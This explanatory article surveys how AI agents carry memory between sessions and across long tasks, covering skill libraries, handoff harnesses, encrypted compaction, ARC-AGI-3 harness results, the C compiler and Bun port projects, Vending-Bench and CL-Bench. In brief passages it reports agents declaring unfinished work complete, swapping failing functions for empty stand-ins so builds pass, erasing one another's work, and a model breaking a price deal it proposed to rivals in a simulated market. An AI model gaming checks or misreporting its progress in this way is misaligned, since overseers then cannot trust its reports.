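The same guide reports results for Scroll, a research system from Alibaba and Columbia University that stores a complete log and has the model write short programs to extract what it needs. Scroll scored 86.7% on the long-context test LOCA_256K, 37.4 points above the previous best agent by Vaughan's account. Because Scroll is a different system, this result doesn't show how much the Codex feature helps.

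### Saving methods as well as facts

By the second day, the payment agent has written a script that sends a test payment and checks that the provider charged it exactly once. If the agent saves the script itself, rather than just a note describing the check, it won't have to work out the steps again.

*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, built a library of skills, stored as programs, in the game Minecraft. The model wrote a short program for a task such as making a tool, ran it, and revised it after errors. If the model judged in a separate check that the program had completed the task, the harness saved it with a description. For each new task, the harness retrieved the skills with the most similar descriptions, and the model could combine them into longer programs.

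A saved program is precise, but it may not record the conditions under which it worked. If the payment provider changes its test system, the agent's script could fail, or report success without testing anything. The agent also needs a good description to find the script again, because a search for "refund test" may miss a script labelled "charge check".

*ReasoningBank* (2025), by Siru Ouyang and colleagues, saves strategies in words. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, then extracts a few general lessons from the success or failure, each with a title, a description and an explanation. The payment agent might save the advice "before repeating a request that moves money, check whether the first one went through". This advice applies to other shops and other providers, while the script works for only one. But it is less detailed than the script and leaves out how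 to make the check with a particular provider.

Strategies can become too general if a model keeps rewriting them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, found that a model told to rewrite its whole memory sometimes reduced a long, detailed document to a few generic lines. Their method therefore keeps separate entries and counts how often each one helped or did harm. One model role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third proposes additions or changes to particular entries. Ordinary code then merges these changes into the document. A specific warning, such as one about double charges, stays word for word unless something changes its entry, whereas repeated compaction could lose it in any rewrite.

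Codex can also carry information between separate conversations, including preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls, according to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation. OpenAI advises users to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions, or in other documentation stored with the code. By that advice, the double charge is suitable for a memory, but the receipts rule belongs in AGENTS.md, where it is kept whether or not Codex saves it as a memory.

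### Handing the job to the next session

When an agent's session ends before the job is done, a new session has to finish it. In November 2025, Anthropic described two ways its coding agents failed on such jobs, VentureBeat reported. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Others joined a project late, saw that much of it was working, and declared the job finished.

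Anthropic's solution was a harness in which an initializer agent runs first and sets up the project. Each later session runs a coding agent, which makes a limited amount of progress and leaves a record for the next session. According to AI Engineer's account of a conference talk, the initializer leaves a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script, a Git repository (which stores every saved version of the code) and markers showing which features pass their tests. Anthropic's engineers chose the data format JSON for the feature list because their models were less likely to overwrite it than a document in Markdown, a simple text format.

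For the payment job, the list might contain "customer can pay by card", "customer can get a refund" and "receipts match the old format". Each starts out marked as failing. In each new session, the agent reads the list and the progress file, chooses one unfinished feature, and works only on that. Anthropic recommends the same pattern in its documentation for the memory tool, and adds that the agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end.

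The feature list keeps the agent from declaring the shop finished when only two features work. It also preserves the receipts instruction, as long as the initializer turned it into a feature. But the list records outcomes and little about how the agent reached them. If the progress file lists "refunds done" but omits three rejected designs, the agent may try one of them again in a later session.

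In this design, continuity depends largely on the harness, which sets the layout and the order of work. Anthropic later built a version in which three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, worked on applications for several hours at a time. Parts of a harness can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the end of its window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to their harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and Anthropic found that the resets had become "dead weight".

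### Reviewing notes between sessions

After 20 sessions, the payment agent's memory directory is untidy. Three files describe the timeout; one gives the provider's old time limit and another gives the new one. In each session, the agent added what it needed at the time and had little reason to stop work and reorganise the directory.

Offline memory review does this job in a separate run. *Generative Agents* used an earlier, simple form in which the model periodically drew general conclusions from recent memories and stored them alongside the originals. Anthropic announced its version, "dreaming", in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation still lists the feature as a research preview.

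A dream reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it has found in the transcripts. It never changes the old store. The developer can inspect the new one, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. A dream usually takes a few minutes to a few hours, and its cost is roughly proportional to the number and length of the sessions.

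For the payment job, a dream could merge the three files on the timeout and keep only the new time limit. It might also find from the transcripts that seven sessions began with the same failed test because nobody had started the database, a pattern that isn't visible in any single session. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also mentions working methods that several agents arrived at separately and preferences that a team shares.

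Developers can steer a dream with general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Here, that instruction could cause the dream to drop the warning about double charges, which began as a debugging note. The old store remains intact, so the developer could still recover the warning, but only if someone noticed it was missing.

### What the 39% figure measures

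In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a memory tool and context editing, its term for automatically clearing old tool results. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the two features together improved performance by 39% over the baseline in an internal test of agentic search, in which an agent looks for information over many steps.

Context editing alone improved performance by 29%, compared with 39% when the memory tool was added. If both percentages use the same baseline, the memory tool raised performance by a further 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08), so most of the improvement came from removing old text from the window rather than from notes. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, Anthropic found that context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents complete work that would otherwise have exhausted their context.

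The announcement doesn't include the baseline score, the number of tasks or a margin of error, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the 39% is. It also gives no indication that notes from one task were available in the next. The result supports the claim that these tools help an agent get through a long search, but it doesn't measure gain over a stateless baseline.

### Notes that people can read and state that they cannot

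Most of the methods above produce text that a person can open and correct, but OpenAI's API can compact a conversation into an encrypted item. When the conversation passes a set length, the service returns this item, which carries the important state and reasoning into the next window in fewer tokens. OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

*Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation for one version of the feature. According to that documentation, the service keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. In the payment job, the receipts instruction would therefore remain readable. The agent discovered the double charge through a tool, so any record of it that survived would be inside the encrypted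 item.

It isn't clear what kind of information the item contains. The forum passage refers to the model's "latent understanding", which could mean something other than ordinary text, but elsewhere OpenAI's documentation calls the result a summary that the model produces. Developers who receive the item can't tell by looking at it.

A readable summary makes failures easier to diagnose than an encrypted item does. Suppose the agent resends a payment request on the third day and charges a customer twice. The developer can check whether a readable summary includes the warning against resending. If the warning is missing, the developer can add it and improve the compaction prompt. If it's present, the agent ignored it, and a better summary wouldn't have helped. With an encrypted item, the developer can restate the warning in a new message but can't tell which of these failures occurred.

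Developers can get some evidence of which facts remain after compaction by asking the model questions. Isabella He's guide does this with a set of questions about the research articles, and the same method works on state that nobody can read. For example, a developer could ask the payment agent what happened when it resent the request. A correct answer would show that the fact had survived, but this method only covers things the developer thinks to ask about.

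Readable notes can be searched with ordinary software, compared with earlier versions and given to a model from another company, none of which is possible with an encrypted item. But the notes may omit some of what influenced the agent, and few people will read 2,000 files. A developer who keeps the full transcript alongside an encrypted item can see everything that went into the item, but not what the model retained from it.

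## How far does carried-over state take an agent on one long task?

A good test of these methods would keep the model and task fixed and change only what the agent carries forward. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, comes closest because researchers have run the same models on the same games with different harnesses.

The benchmark has 135 hand-made games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid, chooses an action, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on rules from earlier ones. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so an agent that finishes a level after thousands of wasted moves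 scores low.

### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's harness, the model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

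After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including early observations about how the game worked.

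OpenAI's harness kept Sol's reasoning and compacted context instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says that Sol thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies when it kept its reasoning, and that compaction raised the score further. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so the size of each effect is unknown.

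Many accounts of this test also mention Sol's score of 7.8% on the official leaderboard. That score comes from the semi-private games, a different set that the foundation doesn't publish, so the gap between 7.8% and 38.3% reflects a change of games as well as a change of harness.

### What Astra's two scores compare

In September 2026, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the foundation can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

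| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Within each row, the weights, games and effort setting are the same, so any difference beyond chance variation between runs comes from the harness. On these games, what the agent carried forward mattered more than how long it thought about each move. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

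Astra had a memory under both conditions, so the gap is between notes the model chose to keep and a fuller record that the software kept for it. Its notes with the Standard harness were good. Astra tracked objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, and a single line could list which parts of a mechanism to extend or retract, and in what order. The notes may have fallen short because Astra, like any agent that writes its own, had to choose what to record before it knew what would matter. An agent with no memory would probably have scored lower still, but the foundation didn't test one.

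If Astra generates no private reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, the adapter has none to retain, and its other feature, compacting the conversation, must account for most of the 96.7%. The table doesn't test this directly. Single scores in the Standard column also call for some caution, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and the foundation doesn't explain why.

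Carrying state forward saved work even when the agent could succeed without it. ARC Prize reports that in the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. The adapter also cost less at every effort setting, with totals of about $17,000 to $23,000, against $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

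### Which harness gives the right score

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in context, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards that reasoning tests a setup that hardly anyone uses, and the low score may look like a weakness of the model.

The foundation wants to compare models from different companies fairly, which is hard if each company supplies its own memory system. The Standard harness provides everything a player needs to solve a game but leaves the model to decide what to keep. The foundation considers that decision part of the ability it is testing, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores.

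OpenAI's settings are better for predicting how a product will perform, and the foundation's are better for finding out whether a model knows what to remember. Neither purpose justifies comparing scores from different harnesses, as the most widely shared comparison after the launch did when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%, so a difference in harness can't explain the gap. Better state helped both models a great deal, but Sol still scored far below Astra.

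Carrying more information forward may also not help if the information is wrong. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept acting on this theory and never recovered. A perfect record of the first level would have included a success that seemed to confirm the mistake.

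The games are also unusually favorable to memory. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. A rule that the agent discovers on its fiftieth move will still be true on its five-thousandth, whereas a supplier's prices or a codebase that other people are editing can change during the task. The foundation itself says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

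### Ordinary files can do the same job

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is evidence that agents don't need hidden state to do well on these games, although Astra's adapter score might suggest they do. Strands, which makes software for building agents, reports the score for Claude Opus 5 with an ordinary set of files and tools. The harness appends every board to a log. It creates a new agent for each round of planning, and that agent searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves its next moves to a file. Over 25 games, the agents wrote 734 scripts. They therefore passed what they learned from one round to the next largely as text and code that a person could read.

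Strands Agents compares this result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, but this result probably comes from the public set, which also has 25 games. The public games seem easier, at least for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness. Strands also let the model run code. A script that searches thousands of possible moves helps the model calculate as well as remember, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

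ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other developers' public-set scores, which range from 5.2% for OpenClaw, an agent with memory and code tools, to 100% for a system called Tycho. The developers report these scores themselves and don't all use the same model, so the ranking can't show whose memory design is best.

Several of the highest-scoring entries share a method, though. The agent writes its theory of the game as a program and checks the program before relying on it. In Retrodict, which scored 99.9% and cost $654, a proposed rule has to reproduce the recorded history of the game before the agent can act on it in the real game. This check would have caught many mistakes like Opus 4.7's, provided the history included at least one event the wrong rule couldn't explain. The check only works if the agent has kept the full record.

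### An agent that rewrites its own harness

In most harnesses, a developer writes the instructions and the agent fills in the notes. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes a system in which the agent changes both while it works. The model's weights stay fixed, and the state has four parts that the agent can edit:

zₜ = (pₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, Mₜ)

Here p is the system prompt, which contains the current strategy and planned experiments. G is a set of subagents for specialised jobs, K is a library of skills written as Python programs, and M is a memory of facts and suspected rules. The model uses the current observation, zₜ and some recent history to choose each action.

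A separate model call, named the Refiner, rereads the raw record at regular intervals and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses. It then edits all four parts, doing much of what an offline memory review does, but while the game continues. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly.

Karten and his colleagues first tested the system on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, where it began with no memories, ready-made tools or advice about the game. It reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built Pokémon harness. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper on agents that revise their own harnesses, the system closed most of the gap to the expert harness, but Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller model, stalled below 20%. A weak model can evidently make its own harness worse,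 since GPT-5-Nano's performance fell by 68% in relative terms when it tried to build its own tools during a task in another system the paper describes.

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Karten compared the system with Hermes, another agent harness that can save skills and memories. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro and played each game without being told the rules.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
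| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| When a game stopped | After 5 times the human actions on a level, 5,000 actions in all, or $100 | After 10,000 actions |

Hermes finished more levels but took so many actions that it earned little for them. The stopping rules in the last row make the action averages harder to compare, because Continual Harness had to stop before it could record a very slow success, which kept its average down. The rules probably affected the costs too. They are less likely to explain the scores, since the looser limit gave Hermes more chances to finish levels.

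The two agents differed widely in how much they used their ability to save work. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes could also save skills and memories, but only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) did so, while 86% ran code. It kept writing new programs to read the grid or search for a route, and then lost them.

Karten credits the advantage to reusing skills and to the Refiner. The evidence is traces from individual games and a count of the agent's actions, and the post includes no run with the Refiner or the skill library switched off. Saved skills supplied over 80% of the actions in some of the best games, but that may be because one routine works on every level of those games. Karten also names the Refiner's judgement as a weakness, because misleading evidence can end up in the agent's model of the game.

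### A C compiler in 2,000 sessions

Software projects take much longer than these games, and an agent can't finish them in one context window. The two best-documented examples come from people who work at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a program that translates C into machine code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

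| | C compiler | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Duration | Two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Cost at API prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Result | 100,000 lines of code | A change of about a million lines |
| What carried the state | Code repository, progress files, task locks, lists of failed approaches | Translation guide, table of memory rules, error lists, original code |
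| Human help | Wrote the tests and improved them as problems appeared | Agreed the rules, watched the runs and changed the workflows |

Carlini's harness was a simple loop. Each session started in a fresh container, with no context from earlier ones, and the agent read the project's notes to find out where things stood. No agent coordinated the others, so each claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name, which told the rest to choose something else. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the shared repository and removed the file, and the loop started a new session.

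The project ran for much longer than any single agent session. Nearly 2,000 sessions among 16 agents is about 125 each, so if the loops ran continuously for two weeks, the average session lasted under three hours.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was a single large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved the problem by writing a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and each agent could work on a different set of files.

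The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim of autonomy in its title. The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Willison (2026) reported that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates coding.

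Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but existing features kept breaking when he later tried to fix the remaining faults. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' code exceeded 60 kilobytes and they never got it under the limit, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. The programs it produces are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off.

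Carlini concludes that the compiler came close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. He had given earlier models the same project, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Notes about failed approaches can keep the next session from repeating them, but the model still has to find an approach that works.

Nobody ran the project without the notes, so their contribution is hard to estimate. Each new session would still have had the code, its history and a list of failing tests. These are part of the environment in Zhao and colleagues' terms, and they may have contributed more to the project than the progress files did.

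### Moving Bun to another language

Sumner put much more effort into written guidance before the agents started. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then worked out from the code when the program should release each piece of memory, and recorded the answers in a table. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows and saw only the changed code, so the first agent's reasoning couldn't influence them.

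According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating Bun into Rust took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to files and divided among 64 agents. Later workflows did the same with failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

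Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed the process instead of the code. Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a repository began to run commands that hid or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for all the packages to compile, some agents swapped functions that had errors for empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours. He put these corrections in the instructions, so they carried over to every later session.

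The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one case, an agent translating the code that stores long filenames had set a block size to 64 and left a comment as a reminder that this was temporary until a later phase supplied the proper value. The reminder remained through every change of session, but nothing in the process made anyone act on it, so the temporary value was still there after the merge. It cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that.

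Anthropic owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) provides outside support for one part of it, Sumner's statement that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison found that his own copy of Claude Code contained the version number of a Bun version that hadn't yet been officially released.

The port demanded less memory from the agents than its size suggests. Most of the work was short jobs that agents could do in parallel, such as translating a file or fixing an error, and they could consult the original code. An agent working on one file rarely needed to know what another had learned from a different file. The guide kept their choices consistent, and the tests caught many of their mistakes. Circular dependencies between parts of the program were harder to divide up, so Sumner used one workflow to decide where each piece of code should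 go and record the decisions, and a second to carry them out.

### A simulated year in business

Running a shop is harder to split up in this way, since today's stock and cash depend on last month's orders. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, uses this dependence in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. In the current version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and works through many millions of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. No person helps during a run, and the main score is an average over five runs.

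In the original version, from 2025, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could store anything else in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries or a searchable database. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who built it, found that every model had some runs that failed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops, and agents rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so the researchers doubted that limited memory was the cause.

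More recent models complete the year. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

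For the version without competitors, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. Competition lowers prices, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent can keep a business going for a year without running it especially well. The final balance also doesn't show what went wrong, because an agent that forgot about a cheap supplier could end the year with the same amount of money as one that never thought to look for one.

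### What METR's time horizon leaves out

The most quoted measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts. To find an agent's 50% time horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and takes the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

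The figure measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the Bun port would probably count similarly.

METR's time horizon doesn't measure the effect of memory separately. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model and runs every task six times independently, but it doesn't compare these runs with ones in which the agent loses its notes. State can still matter within a task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But when an agent fails such a task, the score can't be used to tell whether it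 forgot something or lacked the skill.

By design, METR's time horizon doesn't measure any benefit from memory of earlier sessions. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that a newcomer can do them, and it compares the agents to new hires or freelancers. An employee who has known a codebase for five years would do the equivalent job faster, and an agent with five years of good notes might too.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

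In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

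Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He cites data from OpenAI and Google in which agents working inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend predicts. Missing background knowledge could be part of the reason, since real work depends on past conversations and familiarity with a project. If so, better memory might narrow the gap. But real work also tends to have unclear goals and no automatic test of success, and better notes wouldn't necessarily help with either. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result and not only on whether it passes automatic tests.

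## Do agents get better from one task to the next?

All of these results come from single long tasks. Someone who uses the same agent for months also wants it to do better on later tasks because of what it learned on earlier ones. To measure that, researchers give an agent a series of related tasks and calculate its gain over the stateless baseline.

### Why a high score doesn't show learning

A model can score well on a test without learning anything from experience, as Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on measuring such learning. It may already have had all the skill it needed.

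Suppose two agents answer a series of questions about an unfamiliar database. Each goes through the series twice, once keeping its memory and once losing it after every question. The maximum score is 100.

| | Memory wiped | Memory kept | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 84 | 4 | 20% |
| Agent B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |

Agent A does better than Agent B with or without memory, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs answers today. But experience raised Agent A's score by only 4 points, compared with 20 for Agent B. The runs with and without memory use the same questions, so an easy question raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

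Agent A also had less room to improve. The last column adjusts for this:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. If Agent A had reached 90 with its memory, it would have gained 10 points, fewer than Agent B's 20. But it would have made half of the improvement available to it, while Agent B made only a third. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline score.

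### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, usually called CL-Bench, built around this comparison. It has 301 task instances in six series, and the instances in a series share a hidden structure that the agent can work out only from experience.

| Series | Instances | The agent's job | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
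| Codebase | 19 | Fix reported issues in as few steps as possible | How the code is organised |
| Radio spectrum | 90 | Report which channels are occupied | Which transmitters exist but are often silent |
| Clinical studies | 20 | Estimate patient survival | How definitions and codes differ between studies |
| Database | 40 | Answer questions using few queries | What the tables contain and how they store it |
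| Poker | 120 | Win money from a rule-following opponent | The opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales | 12 | Forecast furniture sales | How each store's sales grow |

In the database series, the tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

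Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each series. They checked that the work was realistic, that knowledge from early instances would help with later ones, and that an agent could improve noticeably within the series. Stringing together questions from existing benchmarks would not meet these requirements, because those questions are designed to be independent of one another.

The simplest system in the comparison keeps everything that has happened in the model's context. It amounts to one long session with no external memory. Asawa and colleagues compared it with these alternatives:

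- Notepad: the agent keeps structured notes, which it updates at every turn and sees at the start of the next.
- Mem0: software extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant.
- ACE: the method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, which updates a playbook after each instance.
- Claude Code and Codex: the agent has one continuous conversation per series and compacts it when it grows long.

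Each system was run five times on most configurations, often with the instances in a different order. In the results below, a reward of 0% matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100% is the maximum. Gain is measured against each system's own stateless baseline. Cost is for one run through all six series.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
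| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
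| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, no dedicated memory system clearly beat keeping the full, plain history, and some did much worse. ACE cost more than three times as much as the plain history with the same model and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems, and the reward figures in the table mostly support this. On gain, however, Mem0 matched the plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad came out slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

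The series are also short enough to favor keeping the full history. A large context window can hold a few dozen instances but not a year of work, and memory systems exist mainly for jobs that don't fit. CL-Bench therefore compares the two approaches where memory systems are least needed. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can run for longer, but longer series would cost more and be harder for experts to validate.

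Even a perfect learner might fall well short of a 100% gain, because an agent has to explore before it can know anything. The best agent's gain of 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that it learned a quarter of what it could have. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which hosts the leaderboard, human performance is still being measured for some of the tasks.

The leaderboard hasn't kept up with new models either. In late November 2026, it listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, although Snorkel's leaderboards for other benchmarks included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic later ran its own experiments on the database series, but the leaderboard doesn't include them. Some of the leaderboard's figures also differ from the paper's. It lists a gain of 22.4% for Mem0, compared with 18.9% for the full history with the same model,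 and 24.1% for both Claude Code and the full history on Sonnet 4.6. The full history still leads on reward, but it has lost most of its advantage in learning.

### What the agents failed to learn

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history learned most clearly in the sales and radio series. Its sales forecasts improved by the third instance and stayed better. In the database series, memory helped mainly by preventing scores of zero on individual questions, which were frequent without it. The codebase, poker and clinical series produced almost no gain.

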